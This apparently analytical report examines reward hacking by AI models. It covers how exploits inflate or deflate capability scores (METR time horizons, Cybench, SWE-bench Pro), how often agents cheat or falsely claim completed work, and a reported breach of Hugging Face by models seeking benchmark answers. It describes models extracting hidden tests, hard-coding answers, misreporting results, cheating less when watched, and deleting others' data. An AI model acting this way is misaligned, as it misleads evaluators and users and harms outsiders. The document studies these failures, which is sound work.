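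In the formula for the loss to users, *n* × *p* × *c*, satiation is meant to lower *p*, the share of tasks that the model games. That would be especially valuable for work that people find hard to check, because users tend to lose more from gamed results they can't spot. It would not reduce the compute spent during training and might increase it. Redwood Research expects that making score-seeking acceptable could bring earlier and more frequent hacking, which could hurt the model's skills. A model that learned its skills in pursuit of a score might also stop trying hard once promised the maximum. The developer could offer extra points for effort, but this might bring the hacking back.

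The idea would also fail if models hack out of habit. A model that has learned to end programs early when tests fail may keep doing so even when it has nothing to gain, whatever it is promised about its score. Redwood Research hopes that a strong desire for the score would prevent such habits, and that developers could find and train away any that remain. It has begun experiments on this but did not publish results with the proposal.

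## Audits of capability tests: scores inflated by exploits

Evaluators also test models after training and publish the results as capability scores. Exploits inflate some of these scores, and the size of this direct cost depends on how people use the scores.

### What people use the scores for

Evaluators also use these scores to judge safety. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, sets a "Critical" threshold for AI that can improve itself. To judge whether a model is near that threshold, evaluators consider its time horizon, meaning how long a task it can finish. In 2025 METR described GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, as a low-risk incremental improvement, partly because its time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes was in line with the trend.

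Governments use test scores to estimate how fast AI is progressing. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of security tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Its November 2025 estimate was 8 months. If newer models exploited the tests more than older ones and nobody noticed, progress would look faster than it was.

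Developers also use scores to decide when a test has become too easy. *Every Model Cheats*, by Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode (2026), reports that Anthropic called the security benchmark Cybench "saturated" because Claude Opus 4.6 passed nearly all of it. Anthropic relied on raw results, according to the paper, and did not check how the model had passed. When the Dreadnode team tested the same model on 23 of Cybench's tasks, it passed 20, but only 15 without cheating.

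### Three time horizons for one model

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures a model's time horizon. METR paid skilled people to do most of its more than one hundred software tasks and recorded how long they took. A model attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human working time. The time horizon is the working time at which that chance is 50%. Programs and people search the runs for exploits, several reviewers check the suspicious ones, and METR normally scores a confirmed exploit as a failure. The roughly 1,000 runs should take about a day, but with restarts and checks the process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

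In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored such runs:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
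|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

A simplified calculation helps explain how the same runs can produce such different results. Suppose a model succeeds in 90% of its attempts at two-hour tasks. At 16-hour tasks, it succeeds honestly in 25% of attempts, fails honestly in 25% and uses an exploit in 50%. Assume also that the odds of success fall by the same factor each time task length doubles, as they roughly do in METR's curve.

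If the exploits count as failures, the success rate at 16 hours is 25%. The odds of success fall from 9:1 at two hours to 1:3 at 16 hours, or by a factor of 3 each time the task length doubles. They are even at 8 hours, which is the time horizon. If the exploits count as successes, the success rate at 16 hours is 75%, and the odds fall only to 3:1. At that rate, they take three more doublings to become even, so the time horizon is 128 hours, eight times the length of the longest task in the example. If the evaluator excludes the exploits, half of the remaining attempts at 16 hours succeed, so the time horizon is 16 hours.

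METR considers none of its three figures robust. It regards any estimate above 16 hours from its tasks as unreliable, and the largest figure is far above that. The middle figure, 71 hours, leaves out attempts that used exploits, so METR had no data for several of the long tasks. Those tasks provide most of the information about where a strong model starts to fail, because it passes nearly all the short ones. The interval around 71 hours therefore runs from less than two working days to more than five working years.

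The 11.3-hour figure looks more reasonable, but it depends on how well METR detected exploits. It also counts every exploited task as one the model couldn't do, which may be wrong. The upper end of its interval, 40 hours, is well above the 16-hour limit.

The scoring rule can also change which model looks stronger. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* compares GPT-5.6 Sol's result with that of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol ranks below Mythos Preview under METR's usual rule and far above it if exploits count as successes.

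METR still had to say something about risk. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. METR doesn't name those benchmarks, and exploits could have inflated them too. An evaluation that was supposed to provide independent evidence therefore ended up leaning partly on the developer's own numbers. (OpenAI also had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.)

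If METR had told the model that any strategy was acceptable, it would have had to count the exploits as successes and report the figure of more than 270 hours, or almost seven weeks of full-time work. The figure would still not show whether the model can do that much research. The model would probably also have used exploits on more of the long tasks, leaving even fewer honest attempts to learn from.

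An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, which METR added to its public chart in April 2026, seems to have had the same problem on a smaller scale. *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* (Smith) puts its time horizon at about 5.7 hours when exploits count as failures and about 13 hours when they count as successes. This is a weaker source, an AI-generated news item based on results that an observer shared. It also describes a time horizon as how long a model can work on its own, which METR explicitly says it is not. If the figures are right, they differ by a factor of 2.3, compared with at least 24 for GPT-5.6 Sol. One likely reason for the smaller gap is that both GPT-5.4 figures are under 16 hours, so METR's tasks could still measure them. The gap still affects the ranking, because GPT-5.4 places above Claude Opus 4.6, which scored about 12 hours, only when exploits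 count as successes.

In November 2026 METR released a larger set of tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new set adds tasks that take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended. In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff to score, and the staff found none of them useful. Longer tasks should reduce the need to extrapolate, and a human reader is probably harder to fool than a test program, though also slower. The title of METR's post on the update, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), still describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

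### Passing and solving in security tests

To test how much exploits inflate scores, the Dreadnode team ran 22 models from seven companies on the 23 Cybench tasks, which are puzzles from public hacking competitions. In each task, the model attacks a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text. Competitors had published solutions to these puzzles, and the models had internet access. Each model attempted every task once under each of three prompts, for a total of 1,518 runs. The team checked every run for signs that the model had looked for a published solution or tried to read the answer from the test environment.

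One of the prompts contained no rule about cheating. It produced 22 × 23 = 506 runs, with these results:

- 210 runs passed, which is 210/506 = 41.5%.
- 78 of the passes involved cheating, which is 78/210 = 37.1%.
- The other 132 runs passed without cheating, which is 132/506 = 26.1%.

The raw score was therefore about 1.6 times the clean score. The ratio varied widely between models. It was 5 for GPT-5.4, which passed 10 tasks but only 2 without cheating, and about 1.3 for GPT-5.5, which passed 19 tasks, 15 of them without cheating.

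This prompt let the models use the search tool however they liked, so a model that looked up a published solution violated no rule. Its score still overstated how well it could break into a system on its own. This is close to a direct observation that an exploit can inflate scores even when it is permitted.

The 37.1% is much higher than earlier estimates of cheating, which were 0.3% of Cybench logs and 3.4% of successful runs. The difference is partly because Kouremetis and colleagues count a search for a published solution as cheating even if it finds nothing. In some of the 78 passes they counted as cheated, the model may have found nothing and then solved the task itself. The earlier audits also examined other models, some of which may have been told not to cheat.

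### Forbidding the exploit

The other two prompts forbade cheating. The standard version told the model to solve the task legitimately and not to search for the solution. The severe version listed the prohibited actions and warned that any of them would mean automatic failure. One model did almost nothing under the standard prompt, so the team excluded those 23 runs and analyzed the remaining 1,495.

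| Prompt | Runs | Passed | Passed without cheating | Runs with a cheating attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 506 | 210 (41.5%) | 132 (26.1%) | 33.0% |
| Standard prohibition | 483 | 204 (42.2%) | 174 (36.0%) | 18.6% |
| Severe prohibition | 506 | 185 (36.6%) | 174 (34.4%) | 8.5% |

The severe prohibition cut cheating attempts by about three quarters and reduced the number of cheated passes from 78 to 11. Eight models still produced at least one cheated pass. In seven runs, a model mentioned the prohibition in its reasoning and cheated anyway.

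The kind of cheating also changed. Runs with a forbidden web search fell from 161 to 25, but runs in which a model looked for the answer inside the test environment rose slightly, from 15 to 20. Seven models that had never done this without a rule did so under the severe rule. Evaluators who rely on a prohibition therefore shouldn't assume that the remaining cheating is of the same kind as before.

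In a shorter account on Dreadnode's website, Kouremetis (2026) writes that the prohibition increased cheating in four models, but the full paper treats the increases as chance. Each model attempted each task only once per prompt, and when neither run involved cheating, the result still changed between prompts 18.9% of the time. Two runs of the same model can therefore differ by about 4 tasks out of 23 by chance. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, went from one cheated pass to two. The largest increase was in Gemini 3 Flash, which attempted to cheat on 7 tasks without a rule and on 16 under the standard prohibition, but even this was not statistically significant after the team corrected for the number of comparisons. Under the severe version, the model did not cheat at all.

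### When a strict score is too low

The prohibition had another effect. The number of clean solutions rose from 132 to 174, or by about a third, so the models could evidently solve more tasks than their clean score without a rule had suggested. A model that looks up the answer after a few minutes never shows whether it could have found it. These are the four models with the most cheated passes in the absence of a rule, with the number of clean solutions in brackets:

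| Model | No rule | Standard prohibition | Severe prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 (8) | 20 (20) | 14 (14) |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 (2) | 11 (9) | 8 (7) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19 (11) | 19 (14) | 18 (17) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 (3) | 11 (10) | 10 (10) |
| Total | 57 (24) | 61 (53) | 50 (48) |

With no rule against cheating, a lenient evaluator would have credited these four models with 57 passes and a strict one with 24. When the team forbade cheating, the models solved 48 to 53 tasks legitimately. The lenient score was therefore 4 to 9 tasks too high, and the strict score was 24 to 29 tasks too low.

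Under the severe prohibition, the 22 models together produced 174 clean solutions. Without a rule, the raw total was 210 and the clean total was 132. If we take 174 as the best estimate of what the models could do without exploits, counting exploits as successes overstated their ability by 36 solutions and counting them as failures understated it by 42, so the right answer was roughly halfway between the two totals.

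The results behind that halfway point differ greatly between tasks. On five of the 23 tasks, all 40 passes without a rule involved cheating, and the models produced only 9 clean solutions under the severe prohibition. On the other 18, the models passed 170 times without a rule, 132 of them cleanly, and produced 165 clean solutions under the severe prohibition. So the models mostly couldn't solve the five hard tasks without cheating, but when they cheated on the rest, they could mostly have solved the task cleanly. I wouldn't rely on the exact numbers, because the division into five and 18 is based on these same results, and some models may have cheated under the prohibition without the auditors noticing.

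The same pattern appears in coding tests. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) audited 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks. The team works at Scale AI, which made SWE-bench Pro. One language model judged whether each pass reflected a real solution, another argued the opposite case, and a third settled disagreements. A pass counted as a violation only if the run contained evidence that the tested model had deliberately used an exploit that affected its grade. The judges could also call a pass unearned without blaming the tested model, for example when weak grading had accepted an unsupported claim.

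On SWE-bench Pro, most violations involved a model finding the finished solution in the project's stored history, the same kind of leak that spoiled the CodeWorld training environments. These are the results for the models that attempted each task once:

| Model | Tasks | Passed | Passed and judged legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 70 | 52 (74%) | 13 (19%) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70 | 36 (51%) | 32 (46%) |
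| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 104 (100%) | 73 (70%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 104 (100%) | 31 (30%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 104 | 96 (92%) | 92 (88%) |

By raw score, each company's newest model looks worse than the one before it. By legitimate passes, both newest models look much better. (The perfect scores of the two older OpenAI models suggest that the sample favored tasks they could pass, so the percentages aren't estimates of the models' scores on the whole benchmark.)

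Counting only legitimate passes doesn't reliably measure ability either. By that count, GPT-5.6 Sol scores less than half as high as GPT-5.1 Codex, a much older model, which is hard to believe. GPT-5.6 Sol used an exploit on 71 tasks. GPT-5.1 Codex passed all 71, and the judges accepted at least 41 of those passes as legitimate. GPT-5.6 Sol could probably have solved many of those 41 tasks honestly, but the benchmark has no record of it trying.

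On tasks that the compared models had passed, the rate of violations rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. Luo and colleagues don't attribute the fall to better training, because they didn't control for whether a model could reach the internet or the project's history. There is some evidence of a real change in OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a separate test on difficult or impossible tasks, in which GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did.

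For a safety decision, a score that is too low may be more dangerous than one that is too high. If a developer releases a model because its score is under some threshold, and the score is low only because the evaluator marked its exploits as failures, the model may be more capable than the developer assumed. METR's figure of 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol could be too low for this reason. In security tests, the exploit may itself be evidence of the ability that worries people. AISI once misconfigured a test, making it unsolvable, and the model being tested ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's test systems. The model failed the task, but a reader who saw only the failure would have missed the attempted break-in, which was the most important result.

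The best remedy is to block the exploit and run the test again. Luo and colleagues did this with a task in which a model had to reconstruct a robot's description from its parts. Three models had passed by downloading the description from the internet. The team cut off internet access and gave each model three fresh attempts, and only one of the nine succeeded. Without the exploit, the models mostly lacked the ability to do the task, at least within three attempts. Nobody could have learned this from the original runs, whether they counted the exploits as passes or failures.

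### What an audit can find

The measured rate of cheating depends on the test, as AISI's figures illustrate. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it tested for cheating on security tasks tried it at least some of the time, where cheating means going outside the scope of the task or breaking an explicit rule. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates over 475 runs per model as 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. Chance alone can move each figure by about 3 percentage points, so the order of the OpenAI models means little.

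In the Dreadnode tests, GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat on 56.5% of tasks when no rule forbade it, 30.4% under the standard prohibition and 8.7% under the severe one. Violations occurred in 68% of GPT-5.6 Sol's passes on SWE-bench Pro and 4% of its passes on a benchmark about writing software tests. Any of these figures is misleading as the model's cheating rate unless the tasks, instructions and denominator are given with it.

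All of them are also minimums, because they include only what the auditor detected. AISI adjusted its monitor, a language model that reads each run, to reduce false alarms, and says the monitor may still miss some cheating. When asked, the models did not reliably admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it. AISI therefore reviews runs by hand for the capability scores it publishes, and says that to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated them. The extra checking slows its evaluations, which is another direct cost.

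Long runs are especially hard to audit. The Dreadnode team first used a language model as a judge and found that it overlooked cheating in runs of more than 100 messages. The average run had about 111. The team then added a program that searched for suspicious patterns, and people resolved the remaining disagreements. Luo and colleagues tested their judges against two team members who had independently labeled 39 runs. The judges matched the human verdict in all 31 cases where the two people agreed, but this comparison excludes the eight runs on which they disagreed, which were the hardest to judge.

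Some audits deliberately leave out unclear cases, and others miss exploits because the evidence is not in the record. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, counts an exploit attempt only when the model's commands show its purpose, because models differ widely in how much of their reasoning they reveal. People checked each case by hand and left out 11 borderline ones. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) includes an automatic measure of reward hacking, which flagged 10 of 11 runs that another benchmark's auditors had ruled to be cheating. It missed the other run because the record did not include the script that revealed the cheating.

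A minimum count of exploits doesn't set an upper or lower limit on the model's ability. Exploits that the auditor misses make the corrected score too high, and exploits on tasks the model would have solved honestly make it too low. The second effect was larger in the Dreadnode runs without a rule, but the first could easily be larger on tests where exploits are harder to see.

Models may also behave differently when they know that someone is watching for cheating. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a tentative post based on a couple of days' work, peralice (2026) placed Anthropic's Claude models in an environment deliberately designed to let them cheat. Adding one sentence that described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behavior cut Fable 5.2's rate of shortcuts from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice chose this sentence because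 it had seemed the most telling in earlier tests, and the result may not generalize.

On a wider set of such environments, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs. At first, peralice took the flagged runs for errors by the automatic grader, because the model's account of its work looked honest. A closer reading showed that the model had reported numbers that differed from the ones in its code, and that the difference changed what the solution did.

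## Deployed systems: gamed work, false completion claims and harm to outsiders

Someone happened to be reading Claude Fable 5.2's work closely when it reported numbers that differed from the ones in its code. Most people who use a coding agent don't read its work that closely, since they use it largely to save time.

### What a bad fix costs

Suppose a company's billing program charges some customers the wrong shipping fee. An engineer asks a coding agent to fix the bug and gives it five test orders with the correct fees. The agent can't find the cause, so it adds lines that recognize the five orders and return the expected fees. The tests pass, the agent reports that it has fixed the bug, and the engineer releases the new version. Three weeks later a customer complains. The engineer has to trace the complaint to the added lines, repair the program and correct the bills sent in the meantime.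 Modern agents often hard-code answers like this, according to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

If the repair takes 4 hours, the tracing 6 and the corrections 2, the total is 12 hours. If the agent had written the same lines but reported that they covered only the test orders, the engineer would have thrown them away and spent 4 hours on the repair. The false claim accounts for the other 8 hours.

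If the agent could not have found the bug, an honest failure would have left the engineer with the same first 4 hours of work. If it could have found the bug with more effort, the exploit caused those hours too. The second case is probably common, because the models in the Dreadnode security tests solved about a third more tasks cleanly when the prompt forbade cheating.

A literally true report can do as much damage as a false one. If the agent had written only that all five tests now pass, the engineer would probably still have released the program and lost the same 12 hours. To prevent most of the loss, the agent would have had to mention the added lines.

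Models also make false claims without exploiting anything. For example, a model may report that it has edited a file when the editing tool failed, and the user then has to discover that the work is missing.

### False claims in OpenAI's own work

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) acknowledges cheating and fabricated research results, and describes a case from the company's internal use. GPT-5.6 Sol changed a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew that it hadn't. The script had set the answer to the known target value. This came out only when someone challenged the model.

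OpenAI estimated how often such behavior happens by simulating the release of GPT-5.6 Sol. It had the model write a new final answer to each of a set of past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, and used an automatic judge to label the answers. GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented whether it had completed its work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5 did in the same kind of simulation.

This is only moderate evidence of an improvement. OpenAI compared many kinds of behavior using a loose statistical threshold, at which about one in ten unchanged categories would appear to have changed. Its simulated rates also typically differed from the real ones by a factor of 1.5, which is about as large as the improvement. Comparing two simulations should cancel some of that error, though.

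The judge may also have missed more of the newer model's false claims. OpenAI says it identified misbehavior by judging the models' written reasoning. In a separate test with unreliable tools and impossible coding tasks, GPT-5.5 often wrote in its reasoning that it would answer as though it had made the changes. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning more often treated the failure as temporary or planned to be open about it, but its final answer sometimes presented unverified work as complete. A monitor that read only the reasoning would miss this, so some of the 30% drop could come from false claims being harder to detect. One kind of false claim did become much rarer in another test, where GPT-5.6 Sol seldom promised to keep working after the conversation ended, which it could not do.

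OpenAI also simulated its own employees' coding sessions. It rates each misbehavior from 0 to 4, and level 3 means something that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. In these simulations, the newer GPT-5.6 Sol reached level 3 more often than GPT-5.5. *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, gives the rate as 0.00251, or about 1 in 400 coding tasks.

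That figure probably leaves out most false completion claims. The card's examples of level 3 include deleting cloud data without approval and disabling monitoring systems, and it says that overclaiming success is usually less severe. The billing agent's report would probably fall below level 3, even though the engineer lost 8 hours because of it.

The rate may also understate how often someone who works with an agent all day encounters a level 3 action, because OpenAI's judge labeled only the last turn of each simulated session. If every turn carried the same independent risk, the chance of at least one level 3 action in a 20-turn session would be 1 − (1 − 0.00251)²⁰, or about 5%. Real turns aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide.

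OpenAI suspects the increase comes partly from the model's greater persistence, especially at the highest reasoning settings, and says instructions stressing persistence can make it worse. It advises users to supervise the model during long sessions, but this also takes time. An engineer who spends 10 minutes checking each of 400 tasks would need about 67 hours to catch one level 3 case. The checks would also catch lesser faults, such as the hard-coded fees, and that may be the better reason to do them.

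### Instructions that forbid shortcuts

Anthropic tests its models on tasks that have no honest solution, so the model must either cheat or fail. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports how often two models cheated on such tasks, some of which involved programming and others operating a computer through its graphical interface.

| Model | Coding, no instruction | Coding, cheating forbidden | Computer use, neutral instruction | Computer use, cheating forbidden |
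|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% | 13.3% | 3.8% |

Forbidding cheating nearly halved Mythos Preview's cheating rate on the coding tasks and cut it by about 70% on the computer tasks. Opus 4.6's rate fell much less on the coding tasks and rose on the computer tasks. The samples may be small. All four coding rates are multiples of 2.5%, which would fit as few as 40 attempts each. If there were 40, Opus 4.6 cheated on only three fewer coding attempts when cheating was forbidden.

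The comparison is between prompts with and without a prohibition, and none of them told the model that shortcuts were acceptable. It therefore gives some idea of what a user gains by forbidding exploits, but not of what a user would lose by allowing them. The difference between saying nothing and giving permission may be small for some models. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to assume it could do anything not explicitly and unambiguously prohibited.

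These rates are much higher than a user should expect on ordinary work, which usually has an honest solution. But in Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, a test of agents that use tools, models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. Users may be especially likely to give an agent work they find hard themselves, which they are also less able to check.

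Results from the same benchmark suggest that a better test can work better than an instruction. Simple protections cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points (87.7%), from about 6.5% to about 0.8%, and the models still completed as many tasks. Users can make some of these changes themselves, for example by keeping a few test orders hidden from the agent. The billing agent could not have written special cases for those.

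An instruction also depends on the user foreseeing the possible exploits. Someone who forbids changes to the test files may not think to forbid hard-coded answers. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants exploits in command-line tasks, chosen so that a program can reliably detect their use, and varies how much the prompt tells the model about them. This can show whether a prompt also prevents exploits that it doesn't mention.

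### Simulated jobs in Gray Swan's tracker

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for safety, launched a public tracker in December 2026 that covers the current models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, as a share of runs averaged over 25 scenarios. It covers 20 models. A news report, Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. Faisal also gives results for more models than the tracker's main page does:

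| Model | Runs with cheating | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | Gray Swan |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | Gray Swan |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | Faisal |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | Faisal |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | Gray Swan |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% | Faisal |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | Gray Swan |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | Faisal |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | Faisal |

Five runs of each of 25 scenarios would make 125 in total, or more if some scenarios have several variants, so GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% could come from a single run. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the best models means little. The gap between them and Gemini 3.8 Flash is much too large to be due to chance.

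Gray Swan's researchers wrote the tracker's simulated scenarios, and a real user's tasks may offer fewer opportunities to cheat. Suppose 1 in 10 of a user's tasks has a shortcut as tempting as those in the benchmark. Over 1,000 tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash would cheat on about 63 and GPT-6.2 Astra on about one. If the share were 1 in 100, the figures would be about 6 and 0.1. The choice of model makes a large difference in either case, but the user can't work out their own loss from the table.

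Gray Swan's idea of cheating is also broader than this report's definition of an exploit. Faisal's account includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers, and it has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 tie in Gray Swan's results, but on peralice's benchmark Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. Nearly all of Fable 5.2's cheating came from two environments, so its average would badly understate the risk for a user whose work resembled them. peralice also gave Fable 5.2 a normal programming task with a known weakness in its scoring, and the model exploited it by doing much of its work outside the part of the program that the test measured.

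### What users report

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* covers 3,607 user reports of misbehaving AI agents, drawn from public posts on sites such as the code-hosting service GitHub. A language model sorted the reports into categories, and nobody verified that the events took place.

The collection's categories include reward hacking (217 reports), faked metrics (87) and tampering with tests (45). One report can belong to several categories, so these three together cover between 217 and 349 reports, or 6.0% to 9.7% of the collection. The largest category, overeagerness, has 1,566 reports.

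The classifier also rated the harm in each report. Across the whole collection, it found no real damage in 40.7% of reports, a recoverable loss in 38.1%, a real cost to recover in 17.1%, and irreversible or critical harm in 3.4%. These shares may differ for reward hacking alone, since deleted files probably account for many of the worst cases.

None of these figures is a hack rate, because nobody knows how many tasks the posters had given their agents. The collection probably also underrepresents gamed work compared with other misbehavior. A user notices a deleted folder quickly, but the billing company noticed nothing for three weeks, and some users with hard-coded answers in their programs never find out. Others may notice the fault but mistake it for an ordinary bug rather than blame the agent.

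### When the user allows the shortcut

The billing example can also be used to test what a user's permission is worth. Suppose that the engineer needs the program for a demonstration the next morning and asks for anything that makes the five tests pass. The table uses the same assumed hours as before. It counts the repair as a loss if the engineer asked for a working program or relied on a report that the agent had fixed the bug:

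| What the engineer asked for | What the agent reported | Hours lost |
|---|---|---|
| A working program | Only the five test orders work | 4 |
| A working program | The bug is fixed | 12 |
| Anything that passes the tests | Only the five test orders work | 0 |
| Anything that passes the tests | The bug is fixed | 12 |

In the last case, the engineer expected a shortcut but then read that the agent had repaired the program, so they released it to customers after the demonstration. The permission made no difference because the engineer relied on the report. With an accurate report, permission prevents the loss of the 4 hours that the engineer would otherwise have expected the agent to save them.

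The table leaves out the developer's permission because it can't change these hours. Permission might have made the agent more or less likely to hard-code the fees, but the engineer would have lost 12 hours to a false report with or without permission.

Users can also give permission without meaning to. In Vaid's teams, the sentence about accepting work that passed the visible tests seems to have had this effect, since 33% of the agents who read it cheated in the first round, when they had no teammate's work to copy. An engineer might easily write a similar sentence to explain how the company reviews code, without agreeing to hard-coded fees. The effect could also grow in a company that runs many agents together. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

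Asking an agent afterwards whether it broke any rules is unreliable, because it may sincerely but mistakenly say no. AISI found that models often described their cheating as allowed even when they acknowledged what they had done, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, the model's reasoning explicitly justified the exploit in 72% of the episodes that had one, often as legitimate problem-solving. An engineer would do better to ask what the program charges for an order that isn't in the tests, or better still, to run such an order.

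### Losses to people outside the task

The engineer could have accepted a shortcut for the demonstration, but not on behalf of the customers who paid the wrong shipping fee, because they had no part in the engineer's conversation with the agent.

Faisal describes a similar loss in one of Gray Swan's test runs. An agent was supposed to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. The user got the extra space, but the other team would have had to rebuild the file and, without a report, work out why it was missing.

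The clearest real case is the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face by OpenAI models looking for the answers to a cybersecurity benchmark. According to Faisal, Hugging Face made the attack public on July 16, and OpenAI acknowledged its models' part in it five days later. The DW news report *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling it a "significant security incident".

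Hugging Face later published a 23-page account of the events. Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more detail from OpenAI, and that its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions because the company was still investigating. OpenAI promised a technical report. It also contributed to Hugging Face's account and published its own short update the same day, but according to Fortune, security researchers and others in the industry kept up the pressure.

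The update gives some idea of how many people had to respond to one exploit, none of whom had any use for the benchmark result the models were trying to improve. OpenAI brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check what the models had done in its own network and in Hugging Face's, and whether they had affected anyone else. METR and Redwood Research agreed to help assess the models' behavior, and a safety committee at OpenAI oversaw the review.

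Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, that members of Congress demanded urgent action to find out what had happened and prevent similar incidents. They also report that Anthropic's agents had broken into companies from supposedly secure test environments, so the problem was not confined to one developer.

A cybersecurity benchmark gives a model permission to attack the targets in the test. If OpenAI had permitted any method of finding the answers, the models would have broken fewer of its rules, but Hugging Face would still have had to investigate the intrusion and repair its systems. If the wider permission had encouraged more attempts, other companies might have had to do the same.

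In Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praises OpenAI's help with the investigation and repairs, and argues that companies will solve AI safety by working together in the open. Hugging Face was entitled to forgive OpenAI, since the loss was its own, but its staff had already spent time dealing with the breach.
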